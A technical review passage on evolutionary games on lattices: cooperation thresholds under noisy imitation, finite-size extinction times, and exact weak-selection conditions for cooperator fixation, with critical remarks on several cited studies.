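In the weak dilemma, a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector, so results for that game do not show how much cost cooperators can bear. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, repeated the analysis for the donation game, with four neighbours, no self-play and K = 0.1. With all payoffs divided by the benefit b, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns m − 4r, where r is the cost-to-benefit ratio, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns n.

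The two strategies coexist only when r is between −0.0688 and 0.0211. At this noise level, defectors take over the whole lattice once the cost exceeds about 2 per cent of the benefit, however large the lattice is. In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out at any positive cost. At r = 0.02, just below the upper limit, cooperators survive on the lattice only in small, isolated clusters.

The four-site approximation wrongly predicts that the cooperators' share drops from 20.6 per cent straight to zero at r = 0.0039, less than a fifth of the true threshold. In the simulations the share declines continuously, with β = 0.58. Defectors follow the same power law at the other end of the range, at the noise level where Szabó and Tőke could not see it. Hauert and Szabó used lattices with more than 1,000 sites on a side and runs of more than a million steps, with each player getting on average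 one chance to update per step. On a smaller lattice the few remaining colonies can all die out by chance while r is still inside the coexistence range.

### Defectors that survive through spite

When r is negative, a cooperator gains by helping, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. A well-mixed population therefore ends up with only cooperators. On the lattice, however, some defectors survive down to r = −0.0688.

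At r = −0.04 a lone defector among cooperators earns 4, but it would earn 4.16 by cooperating. Its defection lowers each neighbour's payoff by 1, from 4.16 to 3.16. Copying depends on who earns more, and the defector earns more than any of its neighbours. Hauert and Szabó follow biologists in calling such behaviour spite, harming oneself to harm others more.

Once a neighbour copies the defector, the two defectors earn 3 each, while the cooperators around them earn 3.16. A defector that compares itself with one of these cooperators switches back with 83 per cent probability. This leaves a single wandering defector again, like the gangs in Szabó and Tőke's model, although errors sometimes let it split in two first.

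The last defectors are hard to remove because a lone defector disappears only if it copies a neighbour who earns less, which happens with a probability of about exp(−(1 + 4r)/K) per step. At r = −0.07 and K = 0.1 this is about 0.07 per cent. Hauert and Szabó print a figure below 0.0003 per cent, which their formula gives only if the sign of r is reversed. On a lattice of 10,000 × 10,000 sites at r = −0.07, just beyond the threshold, about one site in 100,000 still held a defector after ten million steps. Hauert and Szabó could simulate so large a lattice for so long because they kept a list of the rare players and updated only those and their neighbours.

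For r between −0.0688 and 0, the lattice therefore holds fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population would, though the difference is tiny near the lower end. Hauert and Szabó regard this as an anomaly of the four-neighbour lattice, where no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. They say it does not occur with eight neighbours.

### Why some noise helps cooperators

The thresholds depend on the noise K, and cooperators withstand the most temptation to defect at intermediate K. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) maps the upper threshold of the weak dilemma without self-play over a wide range of K, on lattices of 400 to 2,000 sites on a side. On the square lattice with four neighbours, this threshold is highest at K of about 0.32 and falls to 1 both as K goes to zero and as K becomes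 very large, so at either extreme cooperators die out for any b above 1. In the donation game, Hauert and Szabó found that the highest cost at which cooperators survive also peaks, near K = 0.3, and goes to zero at both extremes.

At a fixed temptation, cooperators therefore survive only at intermediate values of K. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that at b = 1.03 this range runs from K = 0.084 to K = 1.151. At both ends of the range, the density of cooperators falls to zero following the power law of directed percolation.

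The payoffs around a small colony suggest why. Take a 2 × 2 block of cooperators among defectors, without self-play. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to the block earns b. At b = 1.03 a defector that looks at the block has good reason to join it. Suppose one does, so that the colony has five members:

```
 b    0    0    0
 1   2b    0    0
 3    2    b    0
 2    2    b    0
 b    b    0    0
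```

Of the five cooperators, the newcomer earns 1, one colony member earns 3 and the other three earn 2. The defector beside the newcomer now exploits two cooperators and earns 2b. One of those two is a colony member who earns 2. If the defector copies that member, the colony gains a complete new row. If the member copies the defector, the colony loses one of its original four. The defector earns more than the member whenever b is above 1, but only by 0.06 at b = 1.03. The cooperators' main advantage, 2 against b, has a margin of 0.97.

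Noise affects narrow margins much more than wide ones:

| Noise K | Chance that a defector next to the original block joins it (2 against b) | Chance that the defector beside the newcomer joins (2 against 2b) | Cooperators at b = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 5% | die out |
| 0.3 | 96% | 45% | survive |
| 3 | 58% | 49% | die out |

The two middle columns give the chance that the defector copies the cooperator it looks at. With almost no noise, defectors win nearly all the close comparisons that decide whether a colony can grow. At K = 0.3 those comparisons are almost a coin toss, while cooperators still win nearly all the comparisons with a wide margin. At K = 3 even a wide margin has little effect on the outcome. The example covers one step in the life of one colony, so it cannot predict the threshold, but it shows why the threshold falls to exactly 1 as K goes to zero: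 2b exceeds 2 as soon as b exceeds 1.

As K grows without limit, the probability of copying a neighbour approaches one half whatever the payoffs, and the game becomes the voter model. The typical size of uniform areas then grows only as the logarithm of time. Hauert and Szabó found that the thresholds for the extinction of cooperators and of defectors both approach r = 0 in this limit, so the range of coexistence shrinks to nothing. They also say that the lattice game becomes a voter model at r = 0, which cannot be true at K = 0.1. A player's own strategy does not affect its payoff at r = 0, but players still have different numbers of cooperating neighbours and so different payoffs. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, the two strategies coexist at these values of r and K.

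### Triangles of neighbours

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki also studied the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Each player has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. The upper threshold equals 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily as K increases, so noise only harms cooperators on this lattice.

The value 3/2 follows from a single triangle of cooperators, each of whom earns 2. At each corner, the triangle touches another whose other two players are defectors, each earning b. If one of these defectors starts cooperating, it earns 1 and the other earns 2b, as on the square lattice. But the remaining defector is also a neighbour of the shared corner player, who now earns 3, so it joins and completes the second triangle if 2b < 3, or b < 3/2. On the square lattice, the cooperator who earns 3 is not a neighbour of the remaining defector, whose highest-earning cooperating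 neighbour earns only 2. Cooperators on the kagome lattice can therefore out-earn the defector by a wide margin at this step, and do not need noise to overcome a small disadvantage.

Triangles alone do little to help cooperators. Szabó and colleagues also arranged players in groups of four in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with a single link from each player to another group. This lattice has many triangles, but its phase diagram is almost the same as that of the square lattice. When a cooperator appears in a neighbouring group, it is the only member linked to the group that supported it. It earns 1 from that link, while its three defecting partners earn b each, so it soon returns to defection.

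One conjecture is that cooperators survive as the noise K goes to zero only if overlapping triangles form a connected network through the whole structure. The triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours meet this condition, and early simulations of both gave a diagram like that of the kagome lattice. The honeycomb and simple cubic lattices have no triangles, and cooperators die out on both as K goes to zero. A line of players linked to their first and second neighbours is an exception. Its triangles form a connected chain, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the upper threshold still falls to 1 as K goes to zero.

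*Cooperation in noisy case* examines random networks in which every player has four neighbours. When these networks contain practically no triangles, they behave much like the square lattice but have more cooperation, which the paper attributes to the lack of closed loops.

The best noise level also depends on the game. In a public goods game, players can contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among the group. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) studies groups of a player and its four neighbours in a network of 100,000 players. Without noise, cooperators survive if the factor is above 2.5. As noise increases, this minimum rises towards 5, the size of the group, at which contributors get back what they put in, so no intermediate noise level is best. This is probably because a player's neighbours all share a group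 even when no link joins them, so the game provides the connections that the square lattice lacks.

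## The same rule on a small lattice: how long coexistence lasts

Between the two thresholds, cooperators and defectors coexist forever on an infinite lattice. On a finite lattice, the mixture must eventually become all cooperators or all defectors. Depending on the number of sites, this can take a few hundred steps or far longer than any computer could simulate.

### Why the mixture ends

In the middle of the coexistence range, the share of cooperators fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so on a large lattice ordinary fluctuations don't bring it close to zero. Cooperators die out only if every colony disappears before another spreads into the space it left. As a rough illustration, if each 10 × 10 area has no cooperators a tenth of the time, independently of the others, then the four areas of a 20 × 20 lattice are all without cooperators one ten-thousandth of the time. For the 25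 areas of a 50 × 50 lattice, the fraction is 10^−25, and an infinite lattice always has a colony somewhere.

Small size by itself harms whichever strategy is rarer, because random fluctuations are more likely to eliminate it. Cooperators are rare near the upper threshold, so the lattice nearly always ends up all-D, while defectors are rare near the lower threshold, so it ends up all-C.

Mathematicians have proved such results for the contact process, the standard model of an infection without immunity, in which infected sites recover at one rate and infect each neighbour at another. *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs* (Schapira and Valesin, 2015) shows that on any connected network of n sites, the infection lasts longer than exp(n/(ln n)^κ), for any κ above 1, if n and the infection rate are large enough. *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (2018)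 proves that, for several kinds of random network, the logarithm of the extinction time, divided by the number of sites, approaches a positive constant. Formulas for the mean extinction time are much harder to obtain. According to *The Eyring-Kramers Law for the Extinction Time of the Contact Process* (2024), rigorous ones existed only for the complete graph, in which every site neighbours every other. None of these theorems covers a game, though colonies of cooperators near the upper threshold behave much like an infection.

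Schapira and Valesin also proved that the extinction time, divided by its mean, approaches an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment. If the mean is a million steps, about one run in ten ends within 105,000 steps and about one in seven lasts more than two million. A mixture that has already survived a million steps will still last about another million on average.

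### Three laws of growth

How fast the wait grows with the size of the lattice depends on the temptation:

| Temptation | Typical time until cooperators die out | Effect of doubling the side L |
|---|---|---|
| inside the coexistence range | exp(aN), with a constant a that shrinks towards the threshold | raises the time to its fourth power |
| at the upper threshold | L^1.77 | multiplies it by 3.4 |
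| above the upper threshold | τ ln N, with a constant τ | adds 1.4τ |

Above the threshold, the number of cooperators eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, and they disappear when only about one is left. If they start on half the sites and their number falls by a factor of e every 100 steps, they disappear after about 850 steps on a 100 × 100 lattice and 1,300 on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice.

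At the threshold, the gaps between colonies widen as t^(1/z), where z = ν∥/ν⊥ is the ratio of the two correlation exponents, so they reach the lattice width L after a time of order L^z. *Directed percolation with an absorbing boundary* gives the same power for a critical process confined between two absorbing walls.

Coexistence ends much sooner in a well-mixed population at its own threshold. Villegas and Meloni calculated lifetimes for 10 to 500,000 players and found that they grow as N^(1/2), while the share of cooperators before extinction shrinks as N^(−1/2). Two competing effects explain both powers. Crowding reduces a share ρ at a rate proportional to ρ², which takes a time of order 1/ρ. Random fluctuations add a variance of ρ/N per step, so they take a time of order Nρ to eliminate the same share. The two times are equal when ρ is about N^(−1/2), and both are then about N^(1/2). On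 the lattice, the lifetime grows as L^1.77, or N^0.88. Leaving aside constant factors, coexistence among 10,000 players lasts 100 steps in the well-mixed population and 3,400 on the lattice.

Lütz, Risau-Gusman and Arenzon (2012), in *Intransitivity and coexistence in four species cyclic games*, found all three laws in one model on a square lattice. The model has four species arranged in a ring. Each species always displaces the next one, and two of the species also displace the one opposite with probability χ. The time by which half the runs had lost a species grew exponentially with N at χ = 0.31, roughly in proportion to N near χ = 0.35, and logarithmically at χ = 0.5. When every player was given new random neighbours at each step, this time grew only logarithmically at both χ = 0.31 and χ = 0.5, so the long coexistence depended on the lattice.

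They also point out that the order of two limits matters. All four species survive at small χ if N goes to infinity first and time afterwards, but at least one species always dies out if time goes to infinity on a lattice of fixed size.

### Reading the threshold from a small lattice

Finite-size scaling uses these laws to extract the behaviour of an infinite lattice from simulations of small ones. Near the threshold, L matters only in proportion to the correlation length, and time only in proportion to the relaxation time. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, write the share of cooperators as

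ρ(t) = t^(−β/ν∥) f(Δ t^(1/ν∥), t^(2/z)/N),

where Δ is the distance from the threshold and f is the same function for every lattice size. For two dimensions, *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* lists z = 1.766 ± 0.002.

At the threshold Δ is zero, so plotting ρ·t^0.45 against t/L^z should put the results for all sizes on a single curve. Saif and Gade did this for a variant of Nowak and May's game in which each cooperator turns into a defector with probability p after every step, so all-D is the only absorbing state. They found that cooperators die out at p = 0.2708 ± 0.0005 when the temptation is 1.05, using lattices of up to 512 sites on a side and discarding the first million steps. They then adjusted z until the curves coincided, and got z = 1.76 ± 0.03.

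Villegas and Meloni obtained the same kind of match for pairwise comparison on lattices with sides of L = 256 to 4,096 sites. Smaller lattices left the common curve after about L^z steps, which is 18,000 steps for L = 256 and 2.4 million for L = 4,096.

Suppose that cooperators on a 40 × 40 lattice last 10,000 steps on average when the temptation is 0.02 below the threshold. When it is only 0.002 below, the correlation length is 5.4 times longer, so a lattice needs 216 sites on a side to be the same size relative to the correlation length. Cooperators on that larger lattice last about 197,000 steps, nearly 20 times as long, while those on a 40 × 40 lattice last less than 10,000. A researcher who ran the small lattice for 100,000 steps at this temptation would find all-D in nearly every run, and might place the threshold too low.

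This error shrinks as L^(−1/ν⊥), or L^(−1.36). If a lattice 50 sites wide gives a threshold 0.01 too low, one 100 sites wide gives a threshold 0.004 too low, and one 500 sites wide 0.0004 too low. Such errors matter because the coexistence range is often narrow. In Hauert and Szabó's donation game at K = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the cost-to-benefit ratio is nearly half the range of positive ratios at which cooperators survive.

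A run that is too short can cause the opposite error, making cooperators appear to survive a temptation that would eventually eliminate them. Just above the threshold, they decline so slowly that some may remain when the simulation stops.

### Swings on a 30 × 30 lattice

In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli came across the problem in a game where players can help by any amount. A player who invests I loses 0.7·I and gives each partner 8(1 − e^(−I)). Players update one at a time by copying their most successful neighbour's investment, with occasional small mutations. In a well-mixed population, investment falls to zero.

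On a 70 × 70 lattice where each player had eight neighbours, average investment settled near 1.05. It fell to about 0.6 when players interacted with everyone within four sites, and to about 0.04 when the radius was five. Ifti and colleagues therefore concluded that cooperation ends at a radius of about five.

Ifti and colleagues then repeated the radius-four case on a 30 × 30 lattice. The swings in average investment were comparable to the average itself, and in many runs investment fell to zero. From this lattice alone, one could have concluded that defection already wins at radius four. A player and its neighbours occupy 81 sites at this radius, which is 9 per cent of the small lattice and 1.7 per cent of the large one, so the small lattice has few parts that can recover independently when one fails. Ifti and colleagues call the fluctuations on small lattices "enormous" but give no measure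 of them, and they did not extrapolate to infinite size.

A 100 × 100 lattice is sometimes large enough to locate the transition. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) compares four lattices from 100 × 100 to 300 × 300 and finds the transition in the same place on all of them. Near the transition, the share of cooperators oscillates on the smallest lattice and hardly at all on the largest. The paper attributes the oscillations to players at the edges of clusters, whose characteristic size does not depend on the size of the lattice.

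### What an average over many runs hides

Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, asked how long the "stable" shares of cooperators in published simulations last. They studied the snowdrift game, the weak prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game that players can decline to join, on square lattices and on networks with a few highly connected players. Players updated their strategies by pairwise comparison at K = 0.1. For each payoff, they averaged over 100 runs the time the population took to become uniform. This time rose steeply in some ranges of payoffs.

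The steepest rise was in the snowdrift game on the lattice, where 25 players were enough to show it. On lattices of 9 and 16 players, Cheng and colleagues could check the simulations against an exact calculation. They built the matrix of one-step probabilities among the 2^N − 2 configurations that contain both strategies and found its largest eigenvalue, ρ. Once the population has settled into its quasi-stationary state, the chance that both strategies are still present is multiplied by ρ at every step, so the mean time until one disappears is 1/(1 − ρ). This agreed closely with the average over 1,000 simulation runs.

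Cheng and colleagues call the steep rise a phase transition. Strictly, a finite lattice with noise cannot have one, because every probability in the matrix varies smoothly with the payoffs, and so does the waiting time. At fixed N, the rise becomes a jump only as K goes to zero, when copying depends solely on which score is higher, as in the deterministic model. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that a jump also develops as N grows, and they leave the formula for the waiting time as a function of N to later work. Lütz and colleagues had already measured how the waiting time depends on N in their four-species game.

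For 36 players the matrix would have nearly 69 billion rows, so Cheng and colleagues simulated a modified snowdrift game in which a population that becomes uniform immediately returns to its previous configuration. The average share of cooperators in this modified game matched the long plateau in the original game, as expected if the plateau is a quasi-stationary state.

They conclude that many earlier studies, including Szabó and Tőke's, mistook this plateau for the true equilibrium. This is correct for any finite lattice, but Szabó and Tőke were interested in the limit of infinitely many sites, where the mixture lasts forever.

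The average over 1,000 runs also changes meaning over time. While all runs are still mixed, it is the quasi-stationary share of cooperators. Each run that ends contributes either 0 or 1, so the final average is the fraction of runs that ended in all-C. In between, the average can take values that no run ever has.

### Has the lattice removed the all-defection state?

All-D is an absorbing state under the rule described in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (October 2026), although the paper credits the lattice with eliminating it. Each player on a 100 × 100 torus plays its four neighbours and imitates them with the pairwise comparison probability at a noise of 0.01. Payoffs change with the overall share of cooperators. The paper describes no mutation, so once every player defects, there is no cooperator left to imitate, whatever the payoffs are.

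In half of the lattice simulations, all-D is both absorbing and, by the paper's equation for a well-mixed population, stable. The equation makes all-D stable whenever mutual defection has a lower payoff (P) than cooperating with a defector (S), as in the simulations with P = 0 and S = 1. A few cooperators placed at random in such a population would decline.

In the simulations, the lattice usually did not reach all-D in the time allowed. Cooperators settled at about 18 per cent of the sites when P = 0 and the temptation was above 3, and at about 35 per cent when P = 2. Each result is an average over 50 runs of 150,000 steps, or 7.5 million steps in total. Even if none of the runs ended in all-D, the mean lifetime could only be put above roughly 2.5 million steps with 95 per cent confidence, assuming a constant chance of extinction at each step. This is evidence of a long-lived mixture, which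 is unsurprising on 10,000 sites.

The paper also reports that lattices of other sizes gave the same shares, and concludes that finite size played no part. But N affects how long a plateau lasts, and hardly affects its height once the lattice is fairly large. Testing the effect on duration would need much smaller lattices or far longer runs.

Some runs may have reached all-D. The plotted cooperation curves are averages of 20 runs. At P = 0 and a temptation of 3.5, the average settled near 0.20 when runs started with many cooperators and near 0.04 when they started with few. The paper interprets the lower value as a separate state with little cooperation, but four runs at 0.20 and sixteen in all-D would also average 0.04. At a temptation of 4.5, the two averages are 0.15 and 0.02, and the lower one is about what three runs at 0.15 and seventeen in all-D would give. Plotting the runs separately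 would show whether some reached all-D.

### When a larger population does not help

In all the mixtures so far, adding sites prolongs coexistence. Coordination games such as the stag hunt behave differently, because the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate and the best reply to a defector is to defect. All-C and all-D are both stable, and cooperators and defectors do not settle into a stable mixture. With rare mutations, the population spends long periods near one of these two states before switching to the other.

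*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (So, Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) calculates how long a population stays near each of its two stable states before switching to the other. In a well-mixed population, this time grows exponentially with the population size N for both states, because roughly enough players to reach the unstable point between them must switch strategy while selection favors switching back. The paper compares this with a ring of patches, each containing many players who play within their patch and sometimes swap places with players in the next one.

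On the ring, a switch can begin in one place. If a group of the right kind, called a critical nucleus, forms by chance, it spreads by itself to the rest of the ring. Only the strategy with the larger advantage against its own kind, the risk-dominant one, can spread in this way. Call a cooperator's advantage among cooperators A = R − T and a defector's advantage among defectors B = P − S. The ring has room for a nucleus only if it is longer than about

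L_c = 2π √[(1/w)(1/A + 1/B)],

where w is the strength of selection, mutations are rare, and the unit of length is set by how far players migrate between strategy changes. Weaker selection or smaller advantages call for a wider nucleus.

So and colleagues simulated the case A = 0.4 and B = 1.0, in which defectors are risk-dominant, with 40 players per patch. The critical length was about 71 patches. A ring of 35 patches switched almost everywhere at the same time, while on a ring of 140 the switch began in one region and spread.

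Below the critical length, both lifetimes grow exponentially with the length of the ring. Above it, the risk-dominant state's lifetime keeps growing, but the other state's lifetime stops growing because the nucleus has the same size whatever the ring's length. On a very long ring, the other state's lifetime should even shorten, because a nucleus has more places to form, though So and colleagues leave out this weaker effect.

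A small population can therefore protect cooperation in this game. With A = 0.4 and B = 1.0, cooperation lasts about as long on a ring just below the critical length as on any larger ring. If the two advantages are reversed, a large ring cannot preserve defection, but a small one can keep a population trapped in it.

So and colleagues studied only rings, though they expect the same behaviour in other games with two stable states. On a square lattice, *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* finds that the same dividing line, A = B, determines whether sparse clusters of cooperators grow or vanish when 20 per cent of players cooperate at the start.

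With mutation, long-run averages are harder to define. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) simulates a game with two stable states. Some runs stay in one state, while others jump to the second after an unpredictable wait. The paper's averages leave out data that had not settled between steps 15,000 and 20,000. They describe the cooperation level within a state but not how long a state lasts, because that information was in the discarded runs.

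## Weak selection on a finite lattice: an exact condition, and rules under which cooperation never gains

Simulation is the only way to find most thresholds in lattice games, but under weak selection mathematicians can solve the donation game exactly for a lattice of any size. They calculate whether payoffs raise or lower a lone cooperator's fixation probability from its neutral value of 1/N.

### Benefits above k times the cost

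In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki, Christoph Hauert, Erez Lieberman and Martin Nowak found a simple rule for large networks in which every player has k neighbours. Under death-birth updating, where the neighbours of a dead player compete for its site, selection favours cooperators if

b/c > k.

On a large square lattice, the benefit must therefore exceed four times the cost with four neighbours and eight times the cost with eight.

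Pair approximation gives a short derivation of the rule. When payoffs matter little, neighbours come to resemble one another long before the overall share of cooperators, x, changes much. Wang and colleagues give the resulting chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates as (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1). For a defector's neighbour, the chance works out to (k − 2)x/(k − 1), which is lower by 1/(k − 1) for every x.

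When a player dies, each contender for the empty site has k − 1 other neighbours, so a cooperating contender has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than a defecting contender. The extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, and cooperating with its own k neighbours reduces its payoff by kc. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if b > kc.

### The correction for a finite lattice

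Pair approximation assumes an infinite network without triangles. In 2007 Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, dropped both assumptions for networks so symmetrical that any two players could swap places without changing the network. The square torus is one of these. Selection favours a lone cooperator there if

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k),

provided that N is larger than 2k. If it isn't, no benefit is large enough. The right-hand side equals k + 2k(k − 1)/(N − 2k), so the threshold is always above k and approaches it as the lattice grows. Chen and colleagues report that Yu-Ting Chen later extended the condition to every network in which all players have k neighbours, and to any number of cooperators placed at random.

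| Lattice | N | Critical b/c with 4 neighbours | Critical b/c with 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 28 | none |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 7 | none |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.4 | 20.4 |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 4.86 | 13.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 4.26 | 9.33 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 4.002 | 8.01 |

The correction matters only on very small lattices. The threshold is within 10 per cent of k on lattices of 9 × 9 or larger with four neighbours, and 13 × 13 or larger with eight. On smaller lattices, the correction can change which strategy is favoured. With four neighbours, for example, a game with b = 5c favours defectors on a 5 × 5 lattice but cooperators on a 6 × 6 lattice.

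Even above the threshold, weak selection raises the fixation probability only slightly. If fitness depends on a player's average payoff per partner, it is

ρ_C ≈ (1/N)[1 + (β/2)(b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2))],

where β is the strength of selection. With c = 1, b = 5 and β = 0.001 on a 10 × 10 lattice with four neighbours, ρ_C rises from 1 per cent to 1.0085 per cent.

Taylor and his co-authors checked the threshold by simulating networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each. Cooperation cost a tenth of baseline fitness, and they ran each combination of N and b/c 10,000 times. The formula correctly predicted whether cooperators reached fixation in more or fewer than 1/N of the runs, even though that cost is not negligible.

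### Tracing ancestors back until they meet

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the most general derivation, which applies to arbitrary networks. On a torus, every step can be done by hand.

Without selection, a player who fills an empty site inherits its strategy from a random neighbour of that site. That neighbour inherited it from a random neighbour of its own site, and so on. A player's ancestry, traced back in time, is therefore a random walk on the lattice. Two players whose walks have met descend from the same individual, so they must have the same strategy.

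Let τ be the average time two walkers, starting at the sites of two given players, take to meet if at each step one of them, picked at random, moves to a random neighbouring site. Allen and his co-authors proved that, after a single cooperator appears at a random site, the two players have different strategies for τ steps on average before the population becomes uniform. If the population takes T steps on average to become uniform, the two players have the same strategy for an average of T − τ steps.

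This makes it possible to compare payoffs. A cooperator competes for an empty site with the other neighbours of the player who died, and these are two steps away from it. Write τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ for the average meeting times of walkers who start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. Summed over the T steps, the payoffs are:

- For the cooperator, −cT + b(T − τ₁), because it always pays c, and a neighbour cooperates for T − τ₁ steps.
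- For a competitor two steps away, −c(T − τ₂) + b(T − τ₃), because it pays c only while it cooperates itself, and its own neighbours are three steps from the first player.

Selection favours cooperation if the first sum is larger. T cancels, which leaves

b(τ₃ − τ₁) > cτ₂.

Two walkers who keep moving are in the long run equally likely to occupy any of the N² pairs of sites. They share a site in N of those pairs, so they meet on average once every N steps.

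1. When two walkers leave a shared site, the first step puts them on neighbouring sites. The rest of the wait takes N − 1 steps, so τ₁ = N − 1.
2. Neighbours never share a site, so the next step always takes one walker to the end of a two-step walk from the other. Hence τ₂ = N − 2.
3. A two-step walk returns to its starting point with probability 1/k. Walkers in that position have already met, so they count as zero in τ₂, although they would need another N steps to meet again. Including those steps raises the average to N − 2 + N/k. One further step takes the walkers to the ends of a three-step walk, so τ₃ = N + N/k − 3.

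The difference τ₃ − τ₁ is N/k − 2, and dividing N − 2 by it gives the critical ratio. On a 10 × 10 lattice with four neighbours, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are 99, 98 and 122, so the ratio is 98/23, or 4.26. τ₂ is smaller than τ₁ because a quarter of two-step walks end where they began and count as a meeting time of zero. The average over the two-step walks that end on a different site is 131.

On the 4 × 4 lattice with eight neighbours, τ₁ and τ₃ are both 15. A competitor's neighbours are then as likely to cooperate as the cooperator's own, so helping neighbours gives the cooperator no advantage, however large b is. On the 3 × 3 lattice with eight neighbours, everyone is next to everyone else and τ₃ is smaller than τ₁, so a larger benefit puts the cooperator at a greater disadvantage. The critical ratio is −8, which Allen and colleagues interpret as a condition for spite. Selection on this lattice favours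 players who give up c to harm a partner, if the harm is more than eight times c.

### Unequal ties and other games

The same method covers lattices on which players have stronger ties to some neighbours than to others, as long as the pattern is the same for everyone. In the condition, k then becomes an effective number of neighbours, 1/Σp², where p is each tie's share of a player's total tie strength. If horizontal neighbours on a square lattice count three times as much as vertical ones, both for playing and for filling empty sites, the four shares are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The effective number is then 3.2, which lowers the critical ratio on a 4 × 4 lattice from 7 to 4.67.

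For games other than the donation game, Allen and his co-authors compare a lone cooperator's chance of taking over with a lone defector's. With payoffs R, S, T and P, the cooperator's chance is higher if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ depends only on the network and the update rule. In the weak dilemma this reduces to b < σ, where b is the temptation. Under death-birth updating on a torus, σ equals ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N). With four neighbours it is 1.07 for 9 players, 1.33 for 16, 1.61 for 100 and 1.67 in the limit of a very large lattice. With eight neighbours the limit is 1.29, and σ is exactly 1 for 16 players, so any temptation above the reward favours defectors.

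In the two simulations by Wang and his co-authors on a 100 × 100 lattice, the temptation was 1.7. On that lattice σ is 1.666, so weak selection slightly favours defectors. This result does not predict that at β = 0.1 the two strategies settle into a long-lived mixture.

### Rules under which help cancels out

Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The order of the two events seems a minor detail, but it removes the whole advantage of the lattice. A player now competes directly with its neighbours, one step away, instead of with players two steps away. The comparison of payoffs becomes

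b(τ₂ − τ₁) > cτ₁.

Since τ₂ is one step less than τ₁, this requires −b > c(N − 1), which is impossible when b and c are positive. Taylor and colleagues obtained the same expression, −b − c(N − 1), using W. D. Hamilton's inclusive fitness. This method adds up an action's effects on all players, weighting each effect by how closely that player is related to the actor.

Their calculation helps show where the benefit goes. Suppose a cooperator gives b to its neighbour Y. Y then has more offspring, and each additional one replaces one of Y's own neighbours. One of these neighbours is the cooperator itself, and the rest are players near it who are likely to share its strategy. Y's gain therefore comes at the expense of players who are, on average, slightly more closely related to the cooperator than Y is, because the cooperator is among them. The gain and the loss cancel except for a remainder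 of −b, and the cooperator still has to pay its cost.

Under death-birth updating, Y's extra payoff helps it when one of its neighbours dies. Y then competes for the empty site with that site's other neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator along the lattice. They are less closely related to the cooperator than Y is, so part of the benefit stays with the cooperator's relatives.

The expression −b − c(N − 1) does not depend on the number of neighbours, so under birth-death updating the lattice is exactly as bad for cooperators as a well-mixed population of the same size. Biologists had known since 1992 that limited dispersal gives cooperators no advantage in some infinite populations. Taylor and his co-authors showed that this also holds for finite populations, whatever the pattern of interaction, if the network is symmetrical enough. Chen and his co-authors then proved that on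 any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, weak selection under birth-death updating lowers the cooperators' chance of taking over from any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

Under pairwise comparison, a player compares its payoff with a neighbour's, so the competitors are again one step apart. Wang and his co-authors give the general condition for this rule, and with the meeting times of a torus it reduces to the same inequality, which cannot be satisfied. This agrees with Hauert and Szabó's simulations at very high noise. The cooperators that survived in those simulations at K = 0.1 depended on payoffs large enough to hold clusters together, an effect that an expansion around zero selection cannot capture.

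### A lattice of groups

Many natural populations consist of groups, with a few individuals moving between them. In *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) put a well-mixed group on each site of a 3 × 3 torus. Individuals play the donation game only within their group, and migrants move to any of the four neighbouring groups at fixed rates. Migration is so rare that one strategy has always taken over a group before the next migrant arrives.

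With D groups of n players each, the probability that a lone cooperator's descendants take over all groups is

ρ_C ≈ 1/(nD) − (β/2n)[b + c(n − 1)].

This is below the neutral value 1/(nD) for any positive b and c. The simulations used n = 18, b = 2 and c = 1. With these values and β = 0.001, the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.565 per cent, about the same as in a single well-mixed population of 162 and below the neutral 0.617 per cent. The result is the same even if migrants prefer some directions, as long as each group sends out as many as it receives.

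This is because payoffs affect only what happens inside a group. A cooperator that migrates into a group of defectors leaves behind the higher payoffs of its old group, so its chances are as poor as those of any lone cooperator in a well-mixed population. Moawad and colleagues show that cooperation then behaves like a harmful mutation with a constant disadvantage of β(c + b/(n − 1)), and that the network of groups affects its fate only as it would affect that of any such mutation. They also find no benefit under stronger selection when fitness depends exponentially on payoff. Their lattice simulations with frequent migration, in which groups repeatedly grow and are then cut back to a fixed size, suggest the same.

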